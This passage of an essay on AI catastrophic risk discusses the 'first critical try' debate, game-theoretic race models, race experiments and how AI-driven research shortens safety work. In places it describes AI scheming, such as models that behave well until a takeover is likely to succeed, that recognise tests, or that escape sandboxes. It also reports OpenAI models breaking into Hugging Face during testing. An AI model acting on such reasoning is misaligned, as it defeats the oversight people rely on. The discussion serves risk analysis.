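If extensive testing lowers the first risk from 10% to 0.1%, the total is still about 20%. More tests of the same kind hardly help, because they do not reproduce the change. Yudkowsky thinks the second risk is very high, while Christiano expects research to reduce it by showing what changes as systems become more capable.

Steam power gives a simple example of a risk that more tests of the same kind would not reveal. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle, reportedly without brakes, and by some accounts drove it into a wall. Engineers could have tested pumps for another century without learning that a steam vehicle needs brakes, because pumps do not move. They might have foreseen the problem by considering what would change once the machine could move. The same reasoning can help AI researchers, but only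 with differences they can imagine.

In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that a try can be more or less of a "first". The first rocket to reach orbit faces many conditions that no earlier rocket has met, while a space capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip faces almost none, even if the astronauts are new.

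The commenter expects the first dangerous AI to be more like the first rocket. Developers usually change several things between models. Unlike a rocket, the AI may also recognise whether it is in a test or really running a company's research. And it may change its mind as it works, because thousands of copies would be making discoveries and discussing them with one another. A short test could miss changes that appear only over a long period of work.

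Even so, the commenter gives people about a two-thirds chance of passing a single critical try if the only problem is their usual optimism about their own projects. At those odds, the chance of passing two independent tries would be 44%. When the commenter also considers the poor understanding of AI, company secrecy and the pressure of a race, the estimated chance of failure rises to 80% or 90% if companies keep to their current plans. These are personal judgements, and the commenter says there is no good way to calculate them. They show that someone can be fairly optimistic about one attempt and very pessimistic about the whole process.

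Sam Marks also expects several critical tries, but he thinks preparation can substantially improve the odds that each succeeds. People can study alignment in weaker systems, use those systems to do safety research and strengthen society's defences. He thinks the value of this work depends on how much time people have, how well they use it and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He expects a limited number of tries, ending either in catastrophe or with AI that can be trusted to handle the problem from then on. His main criticism is that Yudkowsky rarely addresses the best reasons for thinking preparation will help.

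Existing evidence cannot show whether lessons from earlier models will still apply when a system first has a real chance to disempower people. Developers have carried some lessons from one model to the next, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, but neither of the models involved is known to have been able to take over. These successes show only that lessons can still apply after ordinary improvements in AI.

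The essay *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* illustrates this doubt with an imaginary space agency that has not discovered metal. It builds its rockets out of wood and reports good progress because it has switched from maple to oak. Oak may be better, but it brings the agency no closer to a material that can survive burning rocket fuel. The analogy holds only if alignment needs something as different from current methods as metal is from wood. Christiano and Garriga-Alonso dispute this because they expect improved versions of existing methods to keep working.

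Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks problems are particularly likely when AI goes from being less powerful than people to more powerful, because the range of actions available to it expands radically. For example, an AI might become able to hide its actions. His argument supports Yudkowsky's fourth premise, but it doesn't establish that a well-aligned system would start to behave badly once it had more options.

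### Shrinking the untested gap

Developers can reduce the danger by making the critical attempt more like earlier ones. They can increase capability in smaller steps, or test systems in conditions close to those of their eventual use. They can also study why a method works, which would help them predict where it will stop working. If a training method has succeeded on ten models, a developer that understands what the training changed inside them has more reason to trust it on the eleventh than one that knows only that it succeeded.

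Theory does not remove the gap, because researchers who reason about superintelligence use ideas formed in a world that has never contained one, and they also have to hope those ideas apply. But theory and experiments can fail in different ways. A theory that correctly predicts how several new models will behave before anyone tests them gives people better grounds for relying on it than one that only explains past results.

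The other approach is to make the first attempt less critical, so that people could recover from a failure. Developers could limit what a system can access and have several independent monitors watch it. The commenter from the AI Futures Project also suggests paying AI systems for cooperation, so that they have less to gain from a takeover. The commenter places much hope in reading models' internal states, because people could still correct the failure if they caught a dangerous plan early.

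All of these measures depend on assumptions that might be wrong. A developer may put a new system in a sandbox to make the first test survivable, but a system better than any human at computer security could find a way out. Carlsmith observes that relying on the claim that an AI can't do something is itself a critical try for that claim. Using other AIs as guards could create the coordination advantage he describes. Detecting a dangerous plan helps only if the developer then stops, which it may not want to do if a rival is close behind.

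Yudkowsky's response to all such proposals is that if the whole scheme fails, nobody gets to try another. That is true, but it doesn't establish how likely the scheme is to fail. A permanent danger can be managed, as flying is very safe even though planes are still subject to gravity. However, engineers made flying that safe by learning from crashes, and safeguards for the first critical try have to work without that experience.

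### Would anyone know that it had come?

Developers could take special precautions with the critical system if they knew which one it was. Carlsmith doubts that there will be a clear moment when systems become dangerous, because the probability that an attempted takeover would succeed may rise gradually from one system to the next. If that probability were 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% for four successive systems, it would not be obvious which one to count as the first dangerous system.

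The gradual rise also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. If all four systems wanted power but would try to take it only with at least a 40% chance of success, the first three would behave well and the fourth would not. Developers would have seen three apparently aligned models just before the failure. But a system might overestimate its chances and try too early. If people caught it, they would get an unmistakable warning while they could still respond.

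People may still disagree about what a warning means. Christiano expects no reliable "fire alarm" for AI, and he doubts there will be a strong consensus about the danger before AI systems pose a meaningful existential risk each year. Developers could also pass a critical try without realising it. Carlsmith notes that scheming might not arise in the systems they build, in which case the developers would be safe even with poor methods. They might then credit those methods and rely on them again when the danger was real.

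People may not agree on what to look for, since at least three events could count as the first critical try: the first time that AIs could take over if they all conspired, the process of handing safety research over to AI, or the superintelligence that those AI researchers eventually build. A developer waiting for the superintelligence might therefore treat the handover as routine, although a mistake there could determine what gets built later.

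A reader of Carlsmith's essay adds that a process can become critical while people are still able to stop it, if in practice they won't. Companies and governments might depend so heavily on a set of AI systems that they keep them running despite clear signs of trouble. Tests of what the AI can do would then not identify the critical try, because which try was critical would depend on what people were willing to give up.

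## Why competitors make the attempt before they are ready

A developer that suspects its next system is dangerous can stop and study it. But if a rival is close behind, stopping may only let the rival build a similar system first. Economists and game theorists have modeled how cautious developers remain in this position. Most of these models concern a single decisive attempt, so they describe a race's effect on that attempt better than its effect on a long series of corrections.

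### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

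A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the model, all the danger comes from the race, because a team without rivals would gain nothing by going faster and so would choose complete safety.

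Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − D. The second team would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as:

s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e

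The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance falls to 60%. The leader can't go above 0.4. If it chose 0.6, for example, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is better than the payoff of 0.3 it would get by losing.

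The leader gives up most of its own safety because the second team could cut its precautions to overtake, even though the second team never does so.

### More teams and more information

The number of teams matters because a team suffers from its own low safety only if it wins. If the teams are equally matched, each wins half the time when there are two and a tenth of the time when there are ten. Cutting precautions therefore harms a team less on average when there are more teams, while a small gain in speed is still worth having.

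Armstrong and colleagues also vary what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill largely decides who wins, and a team gains little by cutting precautions. With enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
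| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Teams are safest when they don't know how capable any team is, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close gives up safety to stay ahead.

More teams usually mean more danger, but in the table, five teams are safer than two when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

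Public information is sometimes safer than private information. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private. Whether developers should share their progress or keep it secret therefore depends on the kind of race they are in.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case in which nobody knows anything, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies can now compare their released models on public benchmarks, but they know less about their rivals' unreleased models.

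The model leaves out learning from one attempt to the next. It also treats enmity (e) as a fixed attitude, though it depends on how bad a team thinks losing is compared with a disaster. Suppose a team values its own victory at 100, a rival's victory at 50 and a disaster at 0. Losing is half as bad as a disaster, so e = 0.5. If the team comes to see a disaster as much worse, at −400, losing is only a tenth as bad, and e falls to 0.1. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 could then choose complete safety. In this model, a greater fear of catastrophe makes everyone more careful.

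### When the size of the catastrophe makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two players can each deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to do so pays a cost I and has a probability q of success. Success is worth V to the first player and nothing to the second. Failure costs each of them a loss L, whoever caused it. Their expected payoffs are:

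moving first = qV − (1 − q)L − I

waiting = −(1 − q)L

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)L, appears in both lines, so moving first is better by qV − I, however large L is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

For example, suppose that the chance of success is 50%, success is worth 80 and deployment costs 10:

| Loss to each player in a catastrophe | Payoff from moving first | Payoff from waiting | Advantage of moving first |
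|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −20 | −50 | 30 |
| 1,000 | −470 | −500 | 30 |

In both rows, the players would be better off if nobody deployed the system, since each would then get 0. They deploy it anyway because they expect to do even worse by waiting.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which players act against their own interests the "suicide region". With a loss of 100, it runs from 20 to 120. Below 20, the prize is too small to make moving first worthwhile, and above 120 it is large enough to justify the risk to the player who moves. With a loss of 1,000, the region runs from 20 to 1,020. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the region without slowing the players down.

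Tan contrasts this AI race, in which waiting protects nobody, with nuclear deterrence. Under deterrence, a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive as long as its enemy refrains too, so a more destructive war gives both sides a stronger reason to wait.

### What the cancellation depends on

The cancellation depends most on the assumption that if one player waits, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. Suppose the rival would use the extra time to raise its chance of success from 50% to 60%. With a loss of 1,000, waiting would then be worth −400 and moving first −470, so the player should wait. The loss no longer cancels, and a larger loss strengthens the case for waiting.

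This also explains why the two models reach different conclusions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that speeds up makes disaster more likely, so it has to weigh that risk against the prize. In Tan's model, a player's decision to move changes who wins but not the chance of catastrophe. Real developers are probably somewhere in between. A company that hurries may only be doing what a rival would have done a month later, but that month might have been enough to find a serious fault.

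Tan takes the rival's haste as given, because his model begins when the race is already under way. It explains why a player might be unable to leave a race, but not why players enter one. (He distinguishes it from a model by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, in which players choose beforehand and may hold back if the danger is great enough.)

The winner also has to take nearly everything. If the loser received a quarter of the benefits in the example above, the players would wait until the prize was worth 40 instead of 20. If they shared the benefits equally, neither would gain by moving first.

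It must also be true that a player loses as much from a rival's disaster as from its own. This holds for human extinction but usually not for smaller failures, where the company responsible may lose customers and face lawsuits while its competitors gain.

Finally, the players have to think they are equally likely to succeed. If a company believes its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance, a possible loss of 1,000 adds 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 to the value of moving first. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It means the people who fear a catastrophe most may have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they trust themselves more than their competitors. If several companies each believe they are the most likely to succeed, at least some of them are wrong. By the same formula, a company that trusts its rival more than itself has a reason to let the rival go first.

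Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself. It might convince the players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the size of that loss cancels out in Tan's model, so it doesn't affect how fast they race. This is a problem for trial and error, which depends on people becoming more careful after a failure. However, safety in the model improves only with time spent on research before deployment. A real disaster could also teach developers how to make the next system safer, or lead governments to change the rules.

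### More firms competing for the same resources

Tan's players choose only when to deploy. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also considers how firms prepare. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe if it wins.

When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed. Powerful AI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. This supports the finding of *Racing to the Precipice* that adding teams usually increases the danger, although each extra team in that paper brings its own capabilities, while total resources here stay fixed.

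Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms in the market. A firm can expect to benefit from building powerful AI when there are fewer competitors than this, but when there are more, firms keep racing even though they expect the result to do them more harm than good. In University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that they do so because a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The same reasoning is behind Tan's suicide region, although here the number of firms determines whether they end up in it.

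The effect of extra resources also depends on whether the market is above the critical size. Giving every firm more resources always makes AI arrive sooner. In a market with few firms, it may also make the AI safer, because each firm can invest more in both speed and safety. In a crowded market, it makes a catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market but increase it in a market with few firms.

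According to the University of Chicago, the model helps explain why some AI executives warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions of dollars in the technology. A firm that would not slow down alone might still welcome a rule that slowed everyone down. This behaviour is weak evidence for the model, though, because other explanations fit it equally well. An executive may believe that the benefits outweigh the danger, or that their company is unusually careful.

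All three models assume that more safety means less speed. This is often true, since staff who spend a month investigating a fault can't spend it building the next system. But some safety work also improves the product. RLHF, for example, made language models more useful to customers as well as better behaved. The three models' predictions are more plausible for precautions that only cause delay, such as holding back a finished system for further study.

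### What people did in a simulated race

None of these models shows how people would behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put pairs of people in charge of competing technology companies. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338.

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe move took a player one step forward, and an Unsafe move took the player 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in the short term:

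| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Players who tied faced the same kind of risk, but losers did not.

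The average payoffs over nine rounds show how strong the temptation was:

| Behaviour | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| One plays Unsafe once, the other never does | 109 for the risk-taker | 103 | 99 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61 each | 27 each | 7 each |

A single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it adds little risk. But if both players reason this way in every round, they do much worse in the 60% and 90% groups than if both had played Safe. In the 10% group, they do slightly better when both take risks, so Unsafe moves in that group are not necessarily mistakes caused by competition.

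Participants often played Unsafe whether the maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their moves either. The researchers added the 10% group later, and their paper is inconsistent about whether that group played Unsafe more or less often than the others.

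In one of the researchers' statistical models, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. People who had played Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later.

Fernández Domingos and Han also report that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. This is the finding in the paper's title, but the evidence for it is mixed. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. When both had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Falling behind may therefore make a player quicker to start taking risks, but the data do not show that it always makes people less careful.

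The effect of the rival's last move is better supported, but it was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in a second analysis that allowed for differences between pairs. Both patterns came from analyses that the researchers chose after their original predictions failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

The experiment also can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. Every participant had a rival, and Unsafe moves earned more in every round even without counting the prize. To isolate the effect of the race, researchers would need a group that faced the same choices without a rival.

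### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game in races of two to five players. In the larger races, each round's payoff depended on how many players had chosen Safe, and the winners again shared a prize of 100.

The models followed different strategies. Even two models that played Unsafe equally often could respond quite differently to risk, to a rival's last move or to falling behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

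Pham and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the game. Some could repeat the rules but struggled to keep track of the race or calculate their expected payoffs. Describing the same game differently, or doing the arithmetic for a model, could change its later moves. An Unsafe move might therefore reflect a mistake about who was ahead rather than a decision to take a risk.

The researchers treat their results as exploratory and say that the models can't stand in for people. Their experiment is even weaker evidence of how executives would run an AI company. It is more relevant to companies that let AI systems make competitive decisions, since two systems that take risks equally often on average may react very differently to the same rival.

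Neither experiment tested a shared catastrophe. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and the rival kept their earnings. In Tan's model, a catastrophe harms careful and careless players equally. If losses were shared, people might take fewer risks because they could ruin someone else, or more because they expected the other player to ruin them anyway. Researchers could test this by letting one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings.

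### When competition rewards safety

Competition sometimes encourages safety. If two airlines charge the same fare and one crashes often, passengers will choose the other. An AI company could likewise gain customers by offering a model that makes fewer mistakes, or lose them after a scandal. A company may also have to compensate the people it harms, and an insurer may refuse to cover it until it becomes more careful.

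These pressures work for some accidents much better than for others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts accidents by who suffers and how much damage they do. The table gives his examples for AI, with a final failure added for comparison:

| Who suffers | Example | What can reward caution |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, in small and frequent accidents | A user follows bad advice from a model | Customers' choices and reputation, with some help from the courts |
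| Customers, in rare and large accidents | A coding agent introduces a fault that shuts down a client's systems | The same pressures, if customers can judge the risk |
| Outsiders, in small and frequent accidents | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted work | Mainly legal liability |
| Outsiders, in rare and large accidents | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes | Liability, up to what the company can pay, and compulsory insurance |
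| Everyone, in a final failure | AI systems permanently disempower people | Only measures that take effect beforehand |

Customers can reward safety only if they can see it. They soon notice when a chatbot invents facts, but competition gives companies little reason to look for hidden faults.

More competition doesn't reliably make even ordinary products safer. In some of the economic models that Trout reviews, companies selling similar products compete so hard on safety that they spend more on it than it is worth. In others, safety research has a large fixed cost, and a company that loses sales to new competitors has fewer sales from which to recover it. Companies also care less about their reputations as the number of competitors grows.

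Customers have much less influence over accidents that harm other people. OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face, during testing, so someone who was happy with ChatGPT would have had no direct reason to stop using it.

The courts can make a company pay for such harm, but they can't take more than it has. A precaution that would prevent a 1% chance of a $10 trillion accident is worth $100 billion to society. But a company with $500 billion in assets can lose only that much, so the precaution is worth at most $5 billion to the company. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Studies of environmental damage have found that companies take less care when they could not pay for the harm they might cause.

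Competition can make this worse or better, depending on what a company fears. One economic model that Trout discusses distinguishes bankruptcy caused by low profits from bankruptcy caused by an accident. A company that mainly fears an accident may be very careful, because it would lose all its future profits as well as its present assets. But if it mainly fears being driven out of the market, it has less reason to pay for precautions, since it may not survive long enough to benefit from them. A close race for customers moves developers closer to this second fear.

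Insurance can make companies pay some of the cost of a future accident now. If an insurer charges a risky company more each year, the company has a reason to become safer before anything goes wrong. Insurers can also inspect companies, set safety rules and pay for research. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings. It also helps that an insurer covering several rivals has no stake in which of them wins.

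Trout thinks insurers could help most with rare, large accidents that harm outsiders, because customers and courts do the least to make companies prevent them. But a company that could never pay for such an accident has little reason to insure against it, so he argues that governments would have to make the insurance compulsory. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund this research. Insurance can backfire if it makes companies careless, or if insurers compete for business by charging too little. Trout is therefore arguing that a government can design a market in which rivals gain from being safe, not that competition between AI companies already creates one.

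Market pressure, liability and insurance can't work after a failure that ends civilisation, because no customers, courts or insurers would be left. Tan suggests requiring developers to deposit money before they deploy a system. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose its deposit, even if nothing went wrong. In his two-player model, a developer takes full account of the harm to both players only if the penalty is at least twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. He accepts that nobody could deposit that much against the end of civilisation, but even a smaller deposit would make moving first less attractive.

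## Many small steps or a few large ones

Real developers make many attempts, unlike the players in most of the race models, and competition can change the size of the steps between attempts. Step size is how much more capable a system is than the last one that people tested and understood. Small steps make it more likely that a fault appears while it is still harmless. They also give engineers fewer possible causes to check, because less has changed.

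Competition pushes developers towards both small steps and large ones. A company that spends a year perfecting its next release loses sales it needs to pay for more training, which favours frequent releases. Having more developers favours them too. But a developer that fears being copied has a reason to keep its best models private, and a government that fears losing might gather its country's computers into one project. AI that does AI research could also let a company make large advances between releases.

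### How often the lead changes hands

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of AI capabilities. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. These figures include cases where a company's new model overtook one of its own.

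The steps between leaders have been small. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year, or about 2 points every seven weeks. That is less than the uncertainty in a single score. For example, Epoch puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, with a range of 158.4 to 170.3. Some changes of leader may therefore be measurement error, although errors that shift every score together would not affect the order.

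A single company's steps are larger, because its rivals build some of the models in between. The scores of OpenAI's "Pro" models, its strongest versions at the time, rose like this:

| Model | Released | Score | Gain | Time since the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.5 | | |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.7 | 4.2 | 9 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.9 | 3.2 | 12 weeks |
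| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 3.4 | 7 weeks |

Anthropic's steps were less even. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.9 points more than Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 scored only 0.8 more than Opus 4.6. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can study the inside of the other's models, so a smooth record for the whole industry makes each developer's own steps look smaller than they are.

Step size also depends on how long it takes to understand a system. Suppose a company's staff need six months to learn how a model behaves over long use. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by 7 points in that time, and three or four new models take the lead. The newest model is then 7 points beyond the last one anybody understood, even though each release looks like a small step. Releasing models more often doesn't shorten that distance if capabilities keep growing at the same rate, so a race can produce frequent releases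 and large steps at the same time.

### Models that stay inside the company

Some attempts never reach the public. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR identified three recent unreleased models, whose training finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The steps between them may have been small for Anthropic's staff, but customers and regulators will see whichever one the company releases without having seen the earlier ones.

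*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes this secrecy more attractive because competitors can copy published ideas. The public then lacks the information it needs to respond. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that revealing what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The second reason is about safety, but it too exists only because Anthropic has rivals.

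Secrecy can also keep people from correcting a danger that someone else already understands. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had this problem at its uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from the project's laboratory at Los Alamos and found workers storing uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. The army had not told them what they were making, and they did not know that water greatly reduces the amount of uranium needed for such an accident. Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the workers there were told, and the army agreed. Somebody could insist on disclosure because the two sites belonged to one project, whereas competing AI companies have no common superior to do that.

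### AI that does AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic said its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any time.

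These figures don't mean that progress has sped up by the same amount. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Doubling the speed of 90% of the work would help more, making research about 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress at that time. It told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company considered a factor above two plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

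METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also gives METR's reservations that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

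Anthropic may also have been catching up. In August 2025 its best model was nearly 6 points behind GPT-5 on Epoch's index, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was almost level with GPT-5.5 Pro. A company that is catching up can accelerate while the industry's best score keeps rising at its old rate. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated acceleration from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier.

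Sources disagree about how much further this can go. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the gain in productivity it was then seeing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research takes that to mean people working about 40 times as fast, but guesses that five times as fast would be enough. Anthropic employees told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. If experiments are limited mainly by computing power, even very fast researchers will not speed up progress much. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

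If capabilities grow twice as fast, a company that keeps to its usual release schedule takes steps twice as large. It could instead release models twice as often, which would keep each step the same size but give its staff half as long to study each model. If understanding a system takes six months, the newest model would be 14 points beyond the last understood one, rather than 7.

### Less time to study each system

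This is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main argument about safety research. They use a simple model from Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's capabilities stay below the highest level it can handle safely. Safety research raises that level. Risk evaluations show when capabilities are about to exceed that level, but they are useful only if the developer can then hold back, which a race makes harder.

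They then suppose that racing doubles the speed of development. Each generation of AI is replaced twice as quickly, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work. Less safety work gets done at each level, so less has been done in total by the time AI reaches a dangerous level.

This follows if everything else stays the same, but AI might also speed up the safety research. Suppose each level would last four months without a race:

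| | Months at each level | Speed of safety research | Safety work per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Race, safety research no faster | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Race, safety research 50% faster | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Race, safety research twice as fast | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The argument fails in the last row, where safety research keeps up completely. Some safety research probably can keep up. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment tried out repairs within two days, because they had a score to improve. But a fault that appears only after weeks of use takes weeks to find, however quickly an AI can write code. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point to work that depends on society, such as passing laws or reaching an agreement between China and the United States. Better AI may help people deliberate, but it cannot double the speed at which a legislature works.

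The result also depends on how developers divide their resources. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. If computing power were all that mattered, a company at 6% would have to double its share to 12% to make up for having half the time. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research takes a lot of time but little computing power.

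People's attention may be scarcer. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human. Most of the rest may be harmless, but staff see little of the agents' work firsthand. The middle rows of the table therefore seem more realistic than the last one. Racing does reduce the safety work done at each level, though probably by less than half.

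### Can a lead be spent on safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth* and worked on safety at OpenAI, draws a different conclusion from the danger of haste. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that a close race is the most dangerous situation, so the United States should get well ahead of China. It could then give up part of its lead to get safety right when the systems become dangerous. He thinks having a lead of two years instead of two months could be decisive.

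The reply has some support in theory. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader uses its whole advantage to take more precautions. It also makes sense to save time for when it is most useful. Dario Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. He now considers models a rich source of insight, and believes an extra year or two before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). A developer that moved fast early and slowly later could get more out of the same amount of safety work.

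Whether anyone has such a lead depends on who counts as a rival. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind closed ones since January 2026. Leading American companies are often only weeks apart. If six months of safety work were needed, the United States as a whole might have the time, but no single company could take that long without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore requires American companies to cooperate or merge, as well as a lead over China.

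A lead can also disappear before anyone uses it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that catching up tends to be easier than making an advance first, since a follower can train on the leader's published answers. The follower could also steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally rated at level 2 or 3, while stopping the most capable state attackers requires level 5. A government that feared permanent defeat might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

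Being ahead doesn't by itself make a developer use its lead to work on safety. The best test so far is the year that GPT-4 spent in the lead. In July 2023, while it was ahead, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to align superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share. This is one company's record from when its models were far from superintelligent, so it doesn't show that a government would do the same.

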